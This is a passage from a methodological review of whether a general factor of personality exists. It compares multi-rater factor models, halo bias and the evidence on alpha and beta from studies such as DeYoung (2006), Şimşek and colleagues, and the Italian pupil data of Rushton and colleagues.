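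Kim and Sasaki did not have the students jump or take a quiz, so those who expected to do well may have been right. They also had to let the geography and trivia items correlate separately, presumably because people who know about one often do know about the other. The comparison shows that people who rate their personality favourably also rate their abilities favourably, but a study would need actual scores to show that they are wrong to do so.

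The strong link between halo and life satisfaction can also be read in two ways. Kim and Sasaki treat halo as a positive illusion that makes people more satisfied. DeYoung argues that low self-esteem is part of depression, which is a real trait, so removing halo from self-ratings also removes real differences in self-esteem and depression. If he is right, the halo factor is too large and alpha, which includes emotional stability, is too small.

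Anusic and colleagues concluded that halo is a bias, but Hendrikson (2013), in a student paper from the University of Tartu titled *Halo-alfa-beeta mudel isiksuseomaduste kirjeldamiseks*, concluded that it is a sum of positive traits on which raters agree. He used self-ratings from 355 psychology students and, for each student, the summed ratings given by two people close to them. The model that covered both sets of ratings ran into computing problems, so he fitted the two sets separately, calculated each student's predicted score on every factor, and correlated the scores between the sets. The correlations were .46 for halo, .47 for alpha and .66 for beta.

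But a predicted halo score is a weighted sum of the ratings of all five traits, so two such scores can correlate without any shared halo, just as total scores can. Without raters' agreement on single traits to compare it with, the correlation of .46 is weak evidence that halo is shared.

### Why the model needs constraints

One rater's scores on five traits give ten correlations, from which the unconstrained model estimates ten loadings: five on halo, three on alpha and two on beta. A model's degrees of freedom are the number of correlations minus the number of quantities estimated from them. Anusic and colleagues had written that the unconstrained model would have one degree of freedom, but DeYoung counted zero. A model with zero degrees of freedom cannot be tested, because it can generally reproduce any set of correlations.

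In a single rater's scores, halo is the only link between an alpha trait and a beta trait, so the six correlations between alpha and beta traits determine only the products of their halo loadings. Halo loadings of .50 on all five traits give .25 for each pair, and so do loadings of .60 on the alpha traits and .42 on the beta traits. With the first set of loadings, alpha contributes .18 to the correlation between two alpha traits, and beta contributes .18 to the correlation between extraversion and openness. With the second set, the contributions are .07 and .25. Both sets fit perfectly, so we cannot determine from one rater's scores whether alpha is weak or strong.

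Anusic and colleagues solved this by making all five halo loadings equal. DeYoung objected that halo should affect more desirable traits more, so equal loadings imply that all five traits are equally desirable. Suppose, for example, that there is no alpha or beta, and that halo loads .60 on the alpha traits and .40 on the beta traits. Each alpha trait then correlates .24 with each beta trait, so a researcher who assumes equal loadings will expect halo to contribute about .24 to every correlation. The alpha traits actually correlate .36 with one another, and the researcher would attribute the extra .12 to alpha. The beta traits, extraversion and openness, correlate only .16, which would give beta a negative variance.

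DeYoung suggested freeing the halo loadings to see if the model fits better. With one rater, this works only if another part of the model is fixed, for the reason just given. In the later blog discussion, he proposed basing the loadings on other people's ratings of how desirable each description is, as Pettersson and colleagues had done in 2011. The loadings then don't have to be guessed or estimated from the correlations, but this method assumes that a trait's desirability determines how much halo affects it.

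Constraining the alpha loadings can also cause problems. Hendrikson at first made the three loadings equal, and no alpha factor appeared in either set of ratings. Equal loadings require the three alpha traits to correlate equally with one another. In a simpler model of the students' self-ratings, emotional stability correlated .49 with conscientiousness but −.36 with agreeableness, and agreeableness correlated −.25 with conscientiousness. These correlations average close to zero, so a factor with equal loadings could not explain them. When Hendrikson freed the loading of agreeableness, alpha appeared. But correlations like these would make agreeableness load in the opposite direction from the other two traits, so the factor would not be the alpha that Digman described.

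Even with a second rater, the model still needs two constraints, although it has far fewer loadings to estimate than there are correlations. Two raters and five traits give 45 correlations, and the model has 25 loadings (ten on traits, ten on halo and five on alpha or beta).

Cross-rater correlations alone do not determine how well each rater judges the traits. Agreement on a trait is the product of the two raters' loadings, so agreement of .49 could mean .70 for both raters, or .98 for the colleague and .50 for the relative. Correlations between different traits show whether the colleague's advantage is greater for some traits than for others, but not how large it is overall. If the traits are uncorrelated, they do not show even that, and the two loadings cannot be separated for any trait. A model that allows each rater's residuals to correlate freely is therefore least stable when there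 is no general factor. The usual solution is to give both raters the same loading on each trait. If one rater is better than the other by the same proportion on every trait, this leaves *f* correct and distorts only the estimate of what each rater adds.

The second constraint concerns beta, which has only two traits loading on it, extraversion and openness. Their one correlation is not enough to determine two loadings. A true correlation of .36 could come from loadings of .60 and .60 or of .90 and .40, so a researcher has to set the loadings equal or let beta correlate with something else. Alpha does not have this problem because its three traits give three correlations for three loadings.

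Under these constraints, the halo loadings that could not be estimated from a single rater can be estimated from two. The difference *w* − *h* gives halo's contribution to each of the ten pairs of traits, enough to estimate the five loadings and check whether they are equal. A third rater makes the first constraint unnecessary, because three raters provide three agreement figures for each trait, from which to estimate only three loadings.

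### One factor per rater or free correlations

Anusic and colleagues model halo as a single factor for each rater. The main alternative, the correlated-uniqueness model, has no halo factor and instead lets the parts of one rater's scores that the shared traits don't explain correlate in any pattern. Both models usually assume that the rater-specific parts are independent across raters.

The models differ in how many parameters they use to describe each rater's bias. With five traits, there are ten correlations among the parts of a rater's scores that the traits don't explain. The correlated-uniqueness model estimates all ten separately. A model with one factor per rater estimates only five loadings, and each correlation must equal the product of two of them. If a rater's halo leaves a correlation of .30 between agreeableness and conscientiousness and .20 between extraversion and openness,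 the product of those correlations is .06. The correlation between agreeableness and extraversion times the correlation between conscientiousness and openness must then also be .06. Many sources of bias other than halo do not produce this pattern.

Biesanz and West fitted both models to their ratings by targets, peers and parents. Both models estimate 15 trait loadings and 10 correlations between traits from the 105 correlations among the scores. The correlated-uniqueness model also estimates 30 correlations among the residuals, which leaves 50 degrees of freedom. The model with one factor per rater estimates 15 rater loadings instead, which leaves 65.

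| Model | Chi-square | Degrees of freedom |
|---|---|---|
| One factor per rater | 172.29 | 65 |
| Correlated uniqueness | 68.41 | 50 |

Chi-square measures how far the observed correlations are from the ones the model implies, and for a correct model it should be close to the degrees of freedom. The correlated-uniqueness model comes fairly close, although its chi-square is just over the conventional cutoff of 67.5. The model with one factor per rater, which is a restricted version of the correlated-uniqueness model, fits poorly. The restriction raises chi-square by 103.88 for 15 degrees of freedom. If the restriction were correct, a rise of more than 37.7 would occur in only one sample in a thousand, so one general tendency to approve or disapprove is not enough to explain how a single rater's scores correlate.

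Several things could explain the rest. Raters may assume that certain traits go together, for example that calm people are kind. People may also flatter themselves in more than one way. DeYoung's first review cites a 1998 factor analysis by Paulhus and John in which bias about neuroticism was more closely associated with bias about extraversion and openness than with bias about agreeableness and conscientiousness. So someone could exaggerate how bold and brilliant they are without exaggerating how good they are, which a single halo factor would not capture. The results of Anusic and colleagues are also consistent with bias beyond halo, because raters agreed only moderately on alpha and beta, which implies that part of each rater's alpha and beta is specific to that rater.

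Some of what only one rater sees may be real rather than bias. DeYoung pointed out that several raters together often predict outcomes better than one, which means that each sees something real that the others miss. He therefore thought that a finding cited in the manuscript, that 60 to 80% of a single rater's correlations come from biases specific to that rater, was probably an overestimate. Lance, Hoffman and colleagues (2008) make a similar case about performance ratings from different sources, such as bosses and coworkers. They argue that the effects of the source reflect different perspectives on the person, not merely halo.

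If the product rule is wrong, it can distort the trait estimates as well as worsen the fit. Suppose every rater believes that calm people are kind. One factor per rater cannot explain the extra correlation between emotional stability and agreeableness, but a higher correlation between the traits would account for part of it. For each pair of traits, three raters provide three within-rater correlations and six cross-rater ones, and fitting the model reduces the error in the three by adding some error to the six. This inflates alpha. If raters link two traits less strongly than halo predicts, the model underestimates the correlation between those traits.

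The correlated-uniqueness model avoids this problem because it estimates every within-rater correlation freely, so only cross-rater correlations determine how the traits correlate. It also tends to converge more reliably, since it has no rater factors that could explain the same correlations as the traits. It fails with two raters unless an equality constraint is added, and its estimates become erratic when raters barely agree, because estimating the trait correlation then means dividing by a number near zero. DeYoung suggested that low agreement had reduced the trait correlations that Biesanz and West found. In principle the model corrects for this, as dividing *h* by *c* does, but with the same loss of precision.

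The model's main bias is toward a general factor, because it attributes any halo that raters share to the traits. With unrelated traits, *t* = .7, *q* = .5 and halos that correlate .20 across raters, the cross-trait cross-rater correlation is .05 and same-trait agreement is .54. The model's estimate of the trait correlation would then be about .09, when the true value is zero. A finding of no correlation is therefore more convincing than a small positive one, unless private knowledge or low agreement has concealed the link.

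A researcher could reduce this bias by letting the rater factors correlate, which is possible in the other model. But the researcher must then choose between φ and ρ again. If both the traits and the halos are allowed to correlate, the fitting procedure often fails to converge or returns an improper solution.

All of these models add the rater's contribution to the correlation between the traits. Schmitt and Stults note in *Methodology Review* that this kind of factor analysis handles interactions between traits and methods poorly, and they point to Browne's multiplicative model as one solution. In an additive model, halo raises true correlations of .10 and .40 by the same amount. In the multiplicative model, changing the rater shrinks every correlation by the same proportion. If two raters' ratings of each trait correlate .40, then traits that correlate .30 within one rater should correlate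 .12 across raters, and traits that correlate .60 should correlate .24.

The .12 is also the value expected earlier for raters who each see only part of the person. An additive model would attribute the differences (.18 and .36) to bias. The additive model is better if *w* − *h* is about the same for every pair of traits, and the multiplicative model is better if *h*/*w* is about the same. When all the pairs correlate about equally, neither model has an advantage.

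### Extracting the general factor from alpha and beta

Advocates of the general factor usually place it above alpha and beta. The Schmid-Leiman procedure converts such a model into separate shares for the general factor and for what is left of alpha and beta:

1. Estimate each trait's loading on alpha or beta, and the correlation φ between alpha and beta.
2. Attribute φ to a general factor that loads √φ on both.
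3. Multiply each trait's loading by √φ to get its loading on the general factor, and by √(1 − φ) to get its loading on what remains of alpha or beta.

If a trait loads .65 on alpha and φ is .45, the trait loads .44 on the general factor and .48 on the rest of alpha. The squares of these two loadings add up to the square of the original one, so the procedure only divides the variance that alpha already explained. It also assumes that this variance divides in the same proportions for every trait within alpha, so if conscientiousness loads more strongly on alpha than agreeableness does, it must also load more strongly on the general factor.

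Applying the procedure to one rater's scores turns halo into a general factor. Where φ is zero in the earlier table, no general factor exists, but one rater's scores still correlate .43 within alpha or beta and .25 between them. The procedure therefore gives a trait loading of .65 and an alpha-beta correlation of .59, which imply a general factor that loads .50 on every trait, exactly the same as the halo loading. The procedure is always biased in favour of the general factor unless the rater's halo is zero.

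In his second review, DeYoung proposed the same structure but interpreted it differently. He suggested placing halo above alpha and beta as a single factor with two equal loadings, because this would need fewer constraints than a halo factor that acts directly on all five traits. He conceded that it might not be plausible for halo to affect the Big Five only through alpha and beta.

With several raters, a researcher can instead first estimate the trait correlations from only what the raters share, then apply the procedure to those correlations. Rater-specific halo no longer inflates the result, although shared halo still can. But the estimates become unstable when the general factor is weak. As φ approaches zero, the loadings of the two beta traits have to be estimated from a single correlation, the one between them. If alpha traits correlate more strongly with beta traits than traits within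 each group do, the estimate of φ exceeds 1, an impossible value.

The model of Anusic and colleagues is a bifactor model, meaning that the general factor, or halo, acts directly on every trait alongside narrower factors. DeYoung, citing simulations by Greene and colleagues, cautions that bifactor models often fit better than their rivals even when a different model generated the data, because the general factor absorbs variance that comes from other sources.

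### Schimmack's later doubts about alpha and beta

Schimmack has since argued on the blog Replication Index that alpha and beta may not exist either. He and DeYoung agree that there is no general factor above them, but disagree about how much real correlation remains among the Big Five once halo is removed. Schimmack reports that the 2009 paper could not identify alpha when it modelled the Big Five as latent variables. He suspects that alpha comes from questionnaire items that measure two traits at once.

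An item such as "starts quarrels" counts against a person's agreeableness, but moody people may quarrel more whether or not they are unkind. If Marta is moody, her sister and her colleague will both notice the quarrels. The sister will rate her lower on emotional stability, and the colleague will rate her lower on agreeableness. Across many people, one rater's scores for emotional stability will then correlate with another's scores for agreeableness. Comparing raters does not remove this effect, because neither rater is biased. The remedy is to analyse single items and allow each to load on more than one trait.

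Schimmack did this with two questionnaires. He reasoned that a real common cause should affect most of a trait's items, while impure items would produce only scattered links. In the Big Five Inventory, he found that four of the nine agreeableness items had secondary loadings on neuroticism, all small, and that only two conscientiousness items did. He concluded that this did not support alpha.

DeYoung replied with an analysis of 395 adjectives rated by 700 people from a community sample, in which every adjective could load on all five factors. The alpha traits still correlated between .21 and .26 with one another (with neuroticism reversed), extraversion and openness correlated .24, and the resulting alpha and beta correlated only .05. This answers the point about impure items better than an analysis of total scores could. But DeYoung acknowledged that he had not modelled halo, and that modelling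 it properly would require ratings from several people. The .05 is also not clear evidence against a general factor, because the adjectives' secondary loadings could have absorbed variance from halo or a real general factor.

The dispute over beta was similar. In *No Evidence for A Higher-Oder Plasticity Factor* (Replication Index, 2020), Schimmack modelled 15 narrower traits that belong to extraversion or openness and found a slightly negative correlation between the two broad traits. Novelty seeking was linked to both, and he suggested that it accounts for most of what others call beta. A critic in the comments reanalysed the correlations with a method that allows every narrow trait to load on both factors, and found that the factors correlated at .27. The critic also objected that Schimmack had added links between particular narrow traits after seeing the data, which would lower the correlation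 between the broad ones. Schimmack said that he had "never really believed in a beta-factor" and had included it in the 2009 model mainly under pressure from DeYoung.

Evidence from outside the questionnaires could help decide between the two views, because a real common cause should be related to every trait it affects. Schimmack reanalysed a 2019 study by Wright and colleagues that linked alpha to a biological marker of serotonin activity. His model, in which the Big Five were independent and some measures loaded on more than one trait, fitted acceptably. In it, the marker was significantly related to conscientiousness but not to agreeableness (*p* = .089) or neuroticism (*p* = .474), and it could account for a correlation of only about .02 between agreeableness and conscientiousness. Schimmack notes that a single study with nonsignificant results is inconclusive. The same check would still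 work for a proposed cause of the general factor, which should be related to all five traits.

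## What studies of single samples found

Most researchers who collected ratings of the same people from several raters found alpha and beta but little or no correlation between them, and there can be no general factor without that correlation. The main exception is a study of Italian pupils, whose traits correlated so strongly across raters that one factor explained about half of what the raters agreed on.

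### Adults and twins

Colin DeYoung's 2006 study used four reports on each of 490 adults from a community sample, one of them a self-report. DeYoung modelled each of the Big Five as a latent variable representing what the four reports shared. The traits still correlated, in the pattern of alpha and beta. In his reviews on Replication Index, DeYoung adds that alpha and beta did not correlate in this shared part but correlated strongly in the part specific to each rater, as we would expect from halo.

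The self-ratings alone would have suggested a general factor. On the Big Five Inventory, a questionnaire of 44 short phrases, self-rated traits correlated .30 on average within alpha, .25 within beta and .13 between an alpha and a beta trait. If the loadings within each factor are about equal, dividing the last figure by the geometric mean of the first two gives the correlation between alpha and beta, .45. Rushton and Irwing found the same value in Digman's samples and based their general factor on it. In DeYoung's adult sample, this correlation appears in one rater's scores but disappears when several raters' scores are combined.

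His sample was probably large enough to detect a factor of that strength. Rushton and colleagues, who disagree with his conclusion, describe the agreement between his raters as similar to the .34 in their own data. At that level of agreement, their general factor should produce cross-rater correlations of about .06 between alpha and beta traits. With 490 people and four raters, the average correlation across the six pairs of raters would have a standard error of only about .02.

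DeYoung also compared two questionnaires, the Mini-Markers, which use single adjectives, and the Big Five Inventory, which uses phrases. With the Mini-Markers, raters agreed less, the Big Five correlated more weakly with one another, and the higher-order factors alpha and beta were less coherent. Since a latent-variable model already corrects for random disagreement, the result fits the earlier suspicion that raters who agree poorly pick up only a narrow part of each trait.

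Riemann and Kandler (2010), in *Construct validation using multitrait‐multimethod‐twin data*, analysed self-ratings and peer ratings of twins on the NEO-PI-R, a long inventory that divides each of the Big Five into narrower traits. Their models did not support a general factor, and even the alpha factor was at most weak.

Riemann and Kandler also used the twins to study what the raters did not share. Suppose Marta has an identical twin, and both sisters describe themselves more favourably than their friends describe them. If identical twins resemble each other in this way more often than fraternal twins do, what is unique to the self-ratings is partly genetic. They found such genetic effects, especially in self-ratings but also in peer ratings, and interpret these effects as a sign of validity, because the twins may really have qualities that their friends miss. But a tendency to think well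 of oneself could also run in families, and it would produce the same result even if the twins had no such qualities.

McCrae and colleagues (2008) and Danay and Ziegler (2011) also compared several raters, and neither team found a general factor across them.

### German and Turkish students, cell by cell

Şimşek, Koydemir and Schütz (2012) published all their correlations in *A multigroup multitrait-multimethod study in two countries*, so we can work through the test on real data. They recruited 151 students in Germany and 72 in Turkey. Each student filled in the Big Five Inventory and named two close acquaintances, who filled it in about the student. About two thirds of the acquaintances were very close friends, and the rest were relatives.

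The table shows how the German students' self-ratings (columns) correlate with their first informants' ratings (rows), with neuroticism reversed.

| Informant \ Self | Extraversion | Openness | Agreeableness | Conscientiousness | Emotional stability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extraversion | **.48** | .21 | .10 | .06 | .20 |
| Openness | .10 | **.44** | −.05 | .07 | .00 |
| Agreeableness | .09 | .00 | **.53** | .20 | .22 |
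| Conscientiousness | .09 | −.10 | .14 | **.59** | .16 |
| Emotional stability | .10 | .08 | .31 | .19 | **.59** |

Same-trait correlations, in bold, average .53. The six cells that pair two different alpha traits average .20, and the two that pair extraversion with openness average .16. The remaining twelve, which pair an alpha trait with a beta trait, average .05, and four of them are zero or negative.

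The 20 cross-trait correlations average .11, but most of that comes from the eight correlations within alpha and within beta, so the average is weak evidence for a general factor. Friends tended to rate students who called themselves agreeable as calmer and more careful than other students, but hardly more outgoing or curious.

The other pairs of raters give similar results.

| Pair of raters | Same trait | Within alpha | Within beta | Alpha with beta |
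|---|---|---|---|---|
| Germany: self, first informant | .53 | .20 | .16 | .05 |
| Germany: self, second informant | .51 | .10 | .17 | .00 |
| Germany: first and second informant | .53 | .24 | .23 | .10 |
| Turkey: self, first informant | .52 | .30 | .28 | .03 |
| Turkey: self, second informant | .71 | .42 | .25 | .01 |
| Turkey: first and second informant | .48 | .26 | .25 | .02 |

The .42 in the fifth row is based on the assumption that one correlation in the published Turkish matrix has the wrong sign. The matrix shows a correlation of +.37 between self-rated agreeableness and the second informant's rating of neuroticism, while the other eight correlations between these two traits are all negative. With the sign as printed, the average would be .29, and the last column would not change.

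The Turkish students and their second informants are the most informative pair of raters for their sample size, because they agreed so well. A real general factor should be easiest to detect when raters agree this closely. Alpha traits correlated strongly across these two raters, but the correlation between alpha and beta traits was .01.

Rushton and Irwing's model implies a true correlation of about .19 between an alpha and a beta trait. Agreement in these samples was a little over .50, so the last column should average about .10. Its average is .05 in Germany and .02 in Turkey, or about .04 if we weight the countries by their numbers of students. The standard error is roughly .03, so the weighted average is about two standard errors below the predicted .10 and a little more than one above zero. These data are fairly good evidence against a general factor as strong as the one Rushton and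 Irwing proposed, but not against a factor half that strong.

In the German sample, an alpha and a beta trait correlate .15 on average when one rater scores both, and only about a third of that correlation remains when different raters score them. The average is .08 in the students' self-ratings, and .20 and .17 in the two sets of informant ratings. The informants' ratings therefore showed more halo than the students' own, even though the students had picked people who knew them well. Şimşek and colleagues likewise found a weaker method effect in the self-ratings. In this sample, at least, self-flattery was not the main source of the apparent general factor.

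Total scores would have made agreement on a general factor look misleadingly solid. If we add up the five standardised traits for each rater, the German students' totals correlate about .52 with their first informants' totals. That correlation is no higher than the average agreement on single traits, and the twelve cells that pair an alpha trait with a beta trait contribute only .07 of it.

### How the two-factor and general-factor models fitted

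Şimşek and colleagues used correlated-uniqueness models to compare four accounts of the traits. The table gives the chi-square for each, with the degrees of freedom in brackets.

| Model of the traits | Germany | Turkey |
|---|---|---|
| All five correlate freely | 74.06 (55) | 57.77 (55) |
| Alpha and beta | 75.18 (60) | 63.84 (60) |
| One general factor | 108.90 (63) | 116.26 (63) |
| All five unrelated | 117.38 (65) | 119.68 (65) |

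A model with the factors alpha and beta fits the correlations almost as well as a model with ten free correlations, and it uses five fewer parameters. A model with a general factor fits hardly better than one in which the traits are unrelated.

The published results probably understate how well a general factor fits the data. A factor with a free loading on each of the five traits has five parameters, so it should leave 60 degrees of freedom. The published figure of 63 implies that the model had only two free parameters for the general factor and that further constraints restricted its loadings. With free loadings, the factor could at least have reproduced the correlations among the three alpha traits, which are substantial in both countries, and the model's chi-square would have been well below the values in the table.

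Even a free general factor would have had trouble accounting for beta. In the final model for both countries, the latent alpha traits correlate about .40 with one another, and the two beta traits, extraversion and openness, correlate .43. The six correlations between alpha and beta traits average only about .08, and only the one between extraversion and agreeableness (.17) is statistically significant. If a single factor explains the correlations among the alpha traits, extraversion and openness must load weakly on it, because they correlate so weakly with those traits. The factor then cannot explain why extraversion and openness correlate .43 with each other. These trait correlations are better evidence against the general factor here than the difference in chi-square.

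### The Italian pupils

Rushton and colleagues (2009) reached the opposite conclusion. They reanalysed ratings that Barbaranelli and colleagues had collected for 391 pupils aged 13 and 14 at a junior high school near Rome. The pupils rated themselves on the Big Five Questionnaire for Children, which has 13 items for each trait, and a parent and a teacher rated them on a third-person version. Each teacher rated about 15 pupils.

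This was again a correlated-uniqueness model, so a single rater's halo should not have created the result. The general factor loaded .86 on openness, .82 on agreeableness, .80 on conscientiousness, .66 on extraversion and .41 on emotional stability. When Rushton and colleagues placed alpha and beta between the traits and the general factor, it loaded .96 on alpha and .91 on beta. Alpha and beta therefore correlated .87 (.96 × .91), which makes them almost the same factor, whereas they did not correlate at all in DeYoung's adults.

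Rushton and colleagues report that the general factor explains 54% of the reliable variance and 18% of the total variance. The figures differ because, on average, only about a third of the variance in one rater's score for a trait is shared among the three raters. The general factor explains 54% of that third, or about 18% of the total variance. The 54% is the relevant figure for how far the pupils' real traits go together, and the 18% for how much of one teacher's rating of a pupil reflects the general factor.

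They also give two different averages for the correlations among the latent traits. The first, .37, comes from the original analysis by Barbaranelli and colleagues, in which the correlations ranged from .05 to .70. The second, .46, appears in their own discussion. The difference matters because, if every pair of traits correlated equally, the general factor's share of the reliable variance would equal this average. The published loadings imply an average of about .50, closer to the higher figure. If .37 is right, the share would be nearer 40% than 54%. Even .37 is almost twice the German value, which is about .20 after correction for agreement.

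Rushton and colleagues suggest that the pupils' traits correlated so highly because parents and teachers knew the pupils much better than raters usually know their targets. They contrast the pupils with DeYoung's adults, whose raters included neighbours and the adults' own children. They rule out better agreement between raters as the reason, because agreement averaged only .34, about the same as in the studies by DeYoung and by McCrae and colleagues.

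These two arguments are hard to reconcile. If the raters knew the pupils unusually well, they should also have agreed unusually well about each trait, and they did not. Agreement could have stayed low because the teacher and the parent each knew a different side of the pupil in depth. But then it is unclear why their greater knowledge should show up in the correlations between different traits, which also depend on what the raters see in common.

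Another possible explanation is that teachers, parents and the pupils themselves all know the pupils' marks. A boy with excellent marks may strike all three raters as curious and hard-working, and perhaps as pleasant and well-behaved, whatever he is like outside school. The traits with the highest loadings fit this account fairly well. The questionnaire's openness scale covers cultural interests and creativity, and its conscientiousness scale covers precision and keeping commitments. Emotional stability, which has the least to do with being a good pupil, has by far the lowest loading.

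The loadings on other general factors fall in a different order. In the same article, Rushton and colleagues extracted a general factor from the NEO-PI-R self-ratings of Japanese twins aged 14 to 30. The table compares this factor's loadings with those of the Italian pupils and with Musek's.

| Trait | Italian pupils (three raters) | Japanese twins (self) | Musek |
|---|---|---|---|
| Openness | .86 | .30 | .16 |
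| Agreeableness | .82 | .20 | .59 |
| Conscientiousness | .80 | .58 | .43 |
| Extraversion | .66 | .51 | .50 |
| Emotional stability | .41 | .62 | .71 |

Emotional stability has the highest loading in the last two columns and the lowest in the first. Openness has the highest loading among the Italian pupils and the lowest or second lowest elsewhere. Some variation is expected because the samples differ in age, language and questionnaire. Still, if one quality improves all five traits, it is odd that it would mainly affect openness in one group and emotional stability in another.

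If the pupils' traits really correlate .20, as the German students' traits do, the school explanation requires the three raters' shared impression of a pupil as good or bad at school to account for about .11 of the variance in a score. Agreement between raters is .34 and the apparent trait correlation is .46, so the cross-trait cross-rater correlation is .34 × .46, or about .16. A shared impression of that size reproduces both figures if the traits themselves account for another .23 of the variance. Agreement is then .23 + .11 = .34, and the cross-trait cross-rater correlation is .23 × .20 + .11, again about .16.

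So the impression would have to explain about 11% of the variance in every score, or a third of what the raters agree on. That is a lot, but it does not seem impossible for three people who all follow the same child's schooling. The impression would also have to affect emotional stability less than the other traits. A model that included the pupils' marks could test the school explanation. If the correlations between alpha and beta traits shrank sharply once marks were held constant, the explanation would gain support, although good marks could be partly a result of a real general factor.

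### Adoptive families and newer samples

Loehlin and Horn (2012), in *How general is the "General Factor of Personality"?*, also reported a general factor that appeared in both self-ratings and other people's ratings. Their data came from the Texas Adoption Project. Studying adoptive siblings, who grow up together without being genetically related, helps researchers separate genetic influences from the effects of a shared home. It does not separate a quality of the child from an opinion shared by the people around the child, so this study has the same main weakness as the Italian one.

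The most relevant of the newer studies, by DeYoung and colleagues (2026), again found alpha and beta without a consistent correlation between them. It used both everyday trait adjectives and purpose-built Big Five questionnaires, so the finding is less likely to depend on one instrument. The two factors may still have correlated in some samples, but a general factor that is part of human personality should appear across samples and measures.

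Wiedenroth, Connelly and colleagues (2025) used two larger data sets: 664 people with 1,615 informants, and 478 people with 1,434 informants. They divided the ratings into a trait component shared by self-ratings and informants' ratings, an "identity" component found only in self-ratings, and a "reputation" component found only in informants' ratings, and examined which kinds of questionnaire item contribute most to each. They did not set out to test for a general factor, but samples of this size would suit the test well. With 664 people, the average of the twelve alpha-beta cells would have a standard error of about .02 even with one pair of raters per person, and averaging over two or three informants per person would reduce it further. At the German level of agreement, a general factor of the strength Rushton and Irwing proposed would then put that average about five standard errors from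 zero.

Supporters of the general factor have recently compared ratings made by different people at different times. *Using teacher rated sociability and social effectiveness* (2024) reports two studies in which teachers' ratings of adolescents predicted the general factor in the same people's self-ratings as adults. Neither response biases nor cognitive ability explained the association. Halo bias in a teacher's ratings is unlikely to be related to self-flattery in the student's self-ratings years later, so the teachers' ratings probably at least partly reflected something real and lasting.

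However, the teachers rated sociability and social effectiveness, which overlap with extraversion and probably with agreeableness, and the adults' general-factor score includes both traits. Sociable teenagers who become extraverted adults would produce the association even if extraversion had no link to conscientiousness or emotional stability. To test the general factor, the researchers would need to check whether teacher-rated sociability predicts each of the Big Five separately, including those that have little to do with sociability. The effects were relatively small, and the study concludes that defining the general factor as social effectiveness may be too narrow.

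### Why the studies disagree

The table lists the studies that differ most clearly in their people, raters and questionnaires.

| Study | People | Raters | Questionnaire | General factor across raters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeYoung (2006) | 490 adults | Self, relatives, neighbours and others | Big Five Inventory, Mini-Markers | No |
| Riemann and Kandler | Twins | Self, peers | NEO-PI-R | No |
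| Şimşek and colleagues | 223 students | Self, close friends or relatives | Big Five Inventory | Weak at most |
| Rushton and colleagues (2009) | 391 pupils aged 13–14 | Self, parent, teacher | Big Five Questionnaire for Children | Strong |

Differences in agreement between raters do not explain why the studies' results differ. DeYoung's raters and the Italian raters agreed about equally well but gave opposite results, and the German and Turkish raters, who agreed best, gave little sign of a general factor. Low agreement may explain why Biesanz and West did not even find alpha and beta, but it cannot explain why other studies found these two factors without a link between them.

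The statistical model is not a likely cause either, since Şimşek and colleagues and Rushton and colleagues both used correlated-uniqueness models. Some of the apparent disagreement does come from mixing correlations in single raters' scores with correlations in what several raters share. Rushton and colleagues count McCrae and colleagues (2008) among the failures to find a general factor, while Şimşek and colleagues list it among the studies in which alpha and beta correlated fairly strongly. Both descriptions could be accurate if the strong correlation came from single raters' scores, as it did in DeYoung's data. But the .87 for the Italian pupils comes from what several raters share, so mixing the two kinds of result cannot explain it.

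The questionnaire probably matters more. Even in self-ratings, different questionnaires give different patterns, as the averages below show. The averages are based on correlations reported by Replication Index for DeYoung's adults and two online samples. One of the online samples answered the IPIP-100, a set of 100 freely available personality items.

| Self-ratings | Within alpha | Within beta | Alpha with beta |
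|---|---|---|---|
| Big Five Inventory, DeYoung's adults | .30 | .25 | .13 |
| Big Five Inventory, online sample | .25 | .18 | .14 |
| IPIP-100, online sample | .17 | .13 | .18 |

On the Big Five Inventory, traits within alpha or beta correlate more strongly than traits from different factors. On the IPIP-100 they do not, so someone using only that questionnaire might see one general factor where users of the Big Five Inventory see two. The two multi-rater studies that showed alpha and beta most clearly, DeYoung's and that of Şimşek and colleagues, both used the Big Five Inventory. No study listed above gave the Italian children's questionnaire to adults or the Big Five Inventory to the Italian pupils, so we cannot say how much of the difference is due to the items.

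Age alone seems a weaker explanation, though a general factor could fade as people grow up if children's traits are less distinct than adults'. Şimşek and colleagues cite a 2011 study by Slobodskaya that combined self-ratings and informants' ratings of adolescents and found only a slight positive correlation between alpha and beta. If age were the main cause, that correlation should have been much closer to the Italian .87.

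That leaves the raters and the setting in which they know the person. The Italian pupils are the only group in the table whose raters all follow the same measure of performance, school marks, while DeYoung's neighbours and relatives probably saw the adults in quite different situations. Correlations due to a real general factor should persist when raters know the person from different settings, unlike correlations due to a reputation as a good pupil. The most useful next study would therefore keep the Italian questionnaire and age group but add raters who know the pupils only outside school, such as a sports coach or a friend from another town. If teachers' ratings of openness still correlated with coaches' ratings of agreeableness, shared knowledge of marks would no longer be a plausible explanation.

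## What the meta-analyses found

Two meta-analyses, from 2012 and 2013, combined studies that collected both self-ratings and ratings by others. Both found only weak support for a general factor. The second also found that alpha and beta correlated less in samples whose raters had known the target for longer, which is the opposite of what a real general factor should produce. Pooling studies reduces the sampling error that kept single studies from ruling out a weak factor, but it also introduces other possible sources of error.

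### Pooling the matrix one cell at a time

Many studies report how well self-ratings and informants' ratings agree on each trait but leave out the rest of the matrix. Analysts therefore pool each cell separately. Five self-ratings and five informant ratings give 45 cells: 5 for same-trait agreement, 20 for within-rater correlations (10 for each rater) and 20 for cross-trait cross-rater correlations. The procedure has three steps:

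1. For one cell, collect every correlation that the studies report and average them, giving more weight to larger samples.
2. Do the same for the other 44 cells.
3. Put the 45 averages into one matrix and fit the same models to it as to a single sample.

Timo Gnambs's 2013 meta-analysis, *The Elusive General Factor of Personality*, collected 1,481 correlations from 44 articles and three theses. After he merged those that came from the same people, 986 remained, from 56 samples totaling 11,941 people. Each same-trait cell in the correlation matrix drew on 47 to 52 samples, which leaves an average of only about 18 for each of the other 40 cells.

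This imbalance can distort the estimated correlation between two traits, *f* = *h*/*c*, because *h* and *c* come from partly different studies. Suppose 18 studies report all their correlations, with agreement of .40 and cross-trait correlations of .08, so that *f* is .20. Another 32 studies report only agreement, which averages .60 because their raters are spouses. Pooled agreement is then .53, and *f* falls to .15. If the spouses were instead in the studies that reported everything, *f* would come out too high. The correlation between alpha and beta is less vulnerable because it depends on the relative sizes of the cross-trait correlations.

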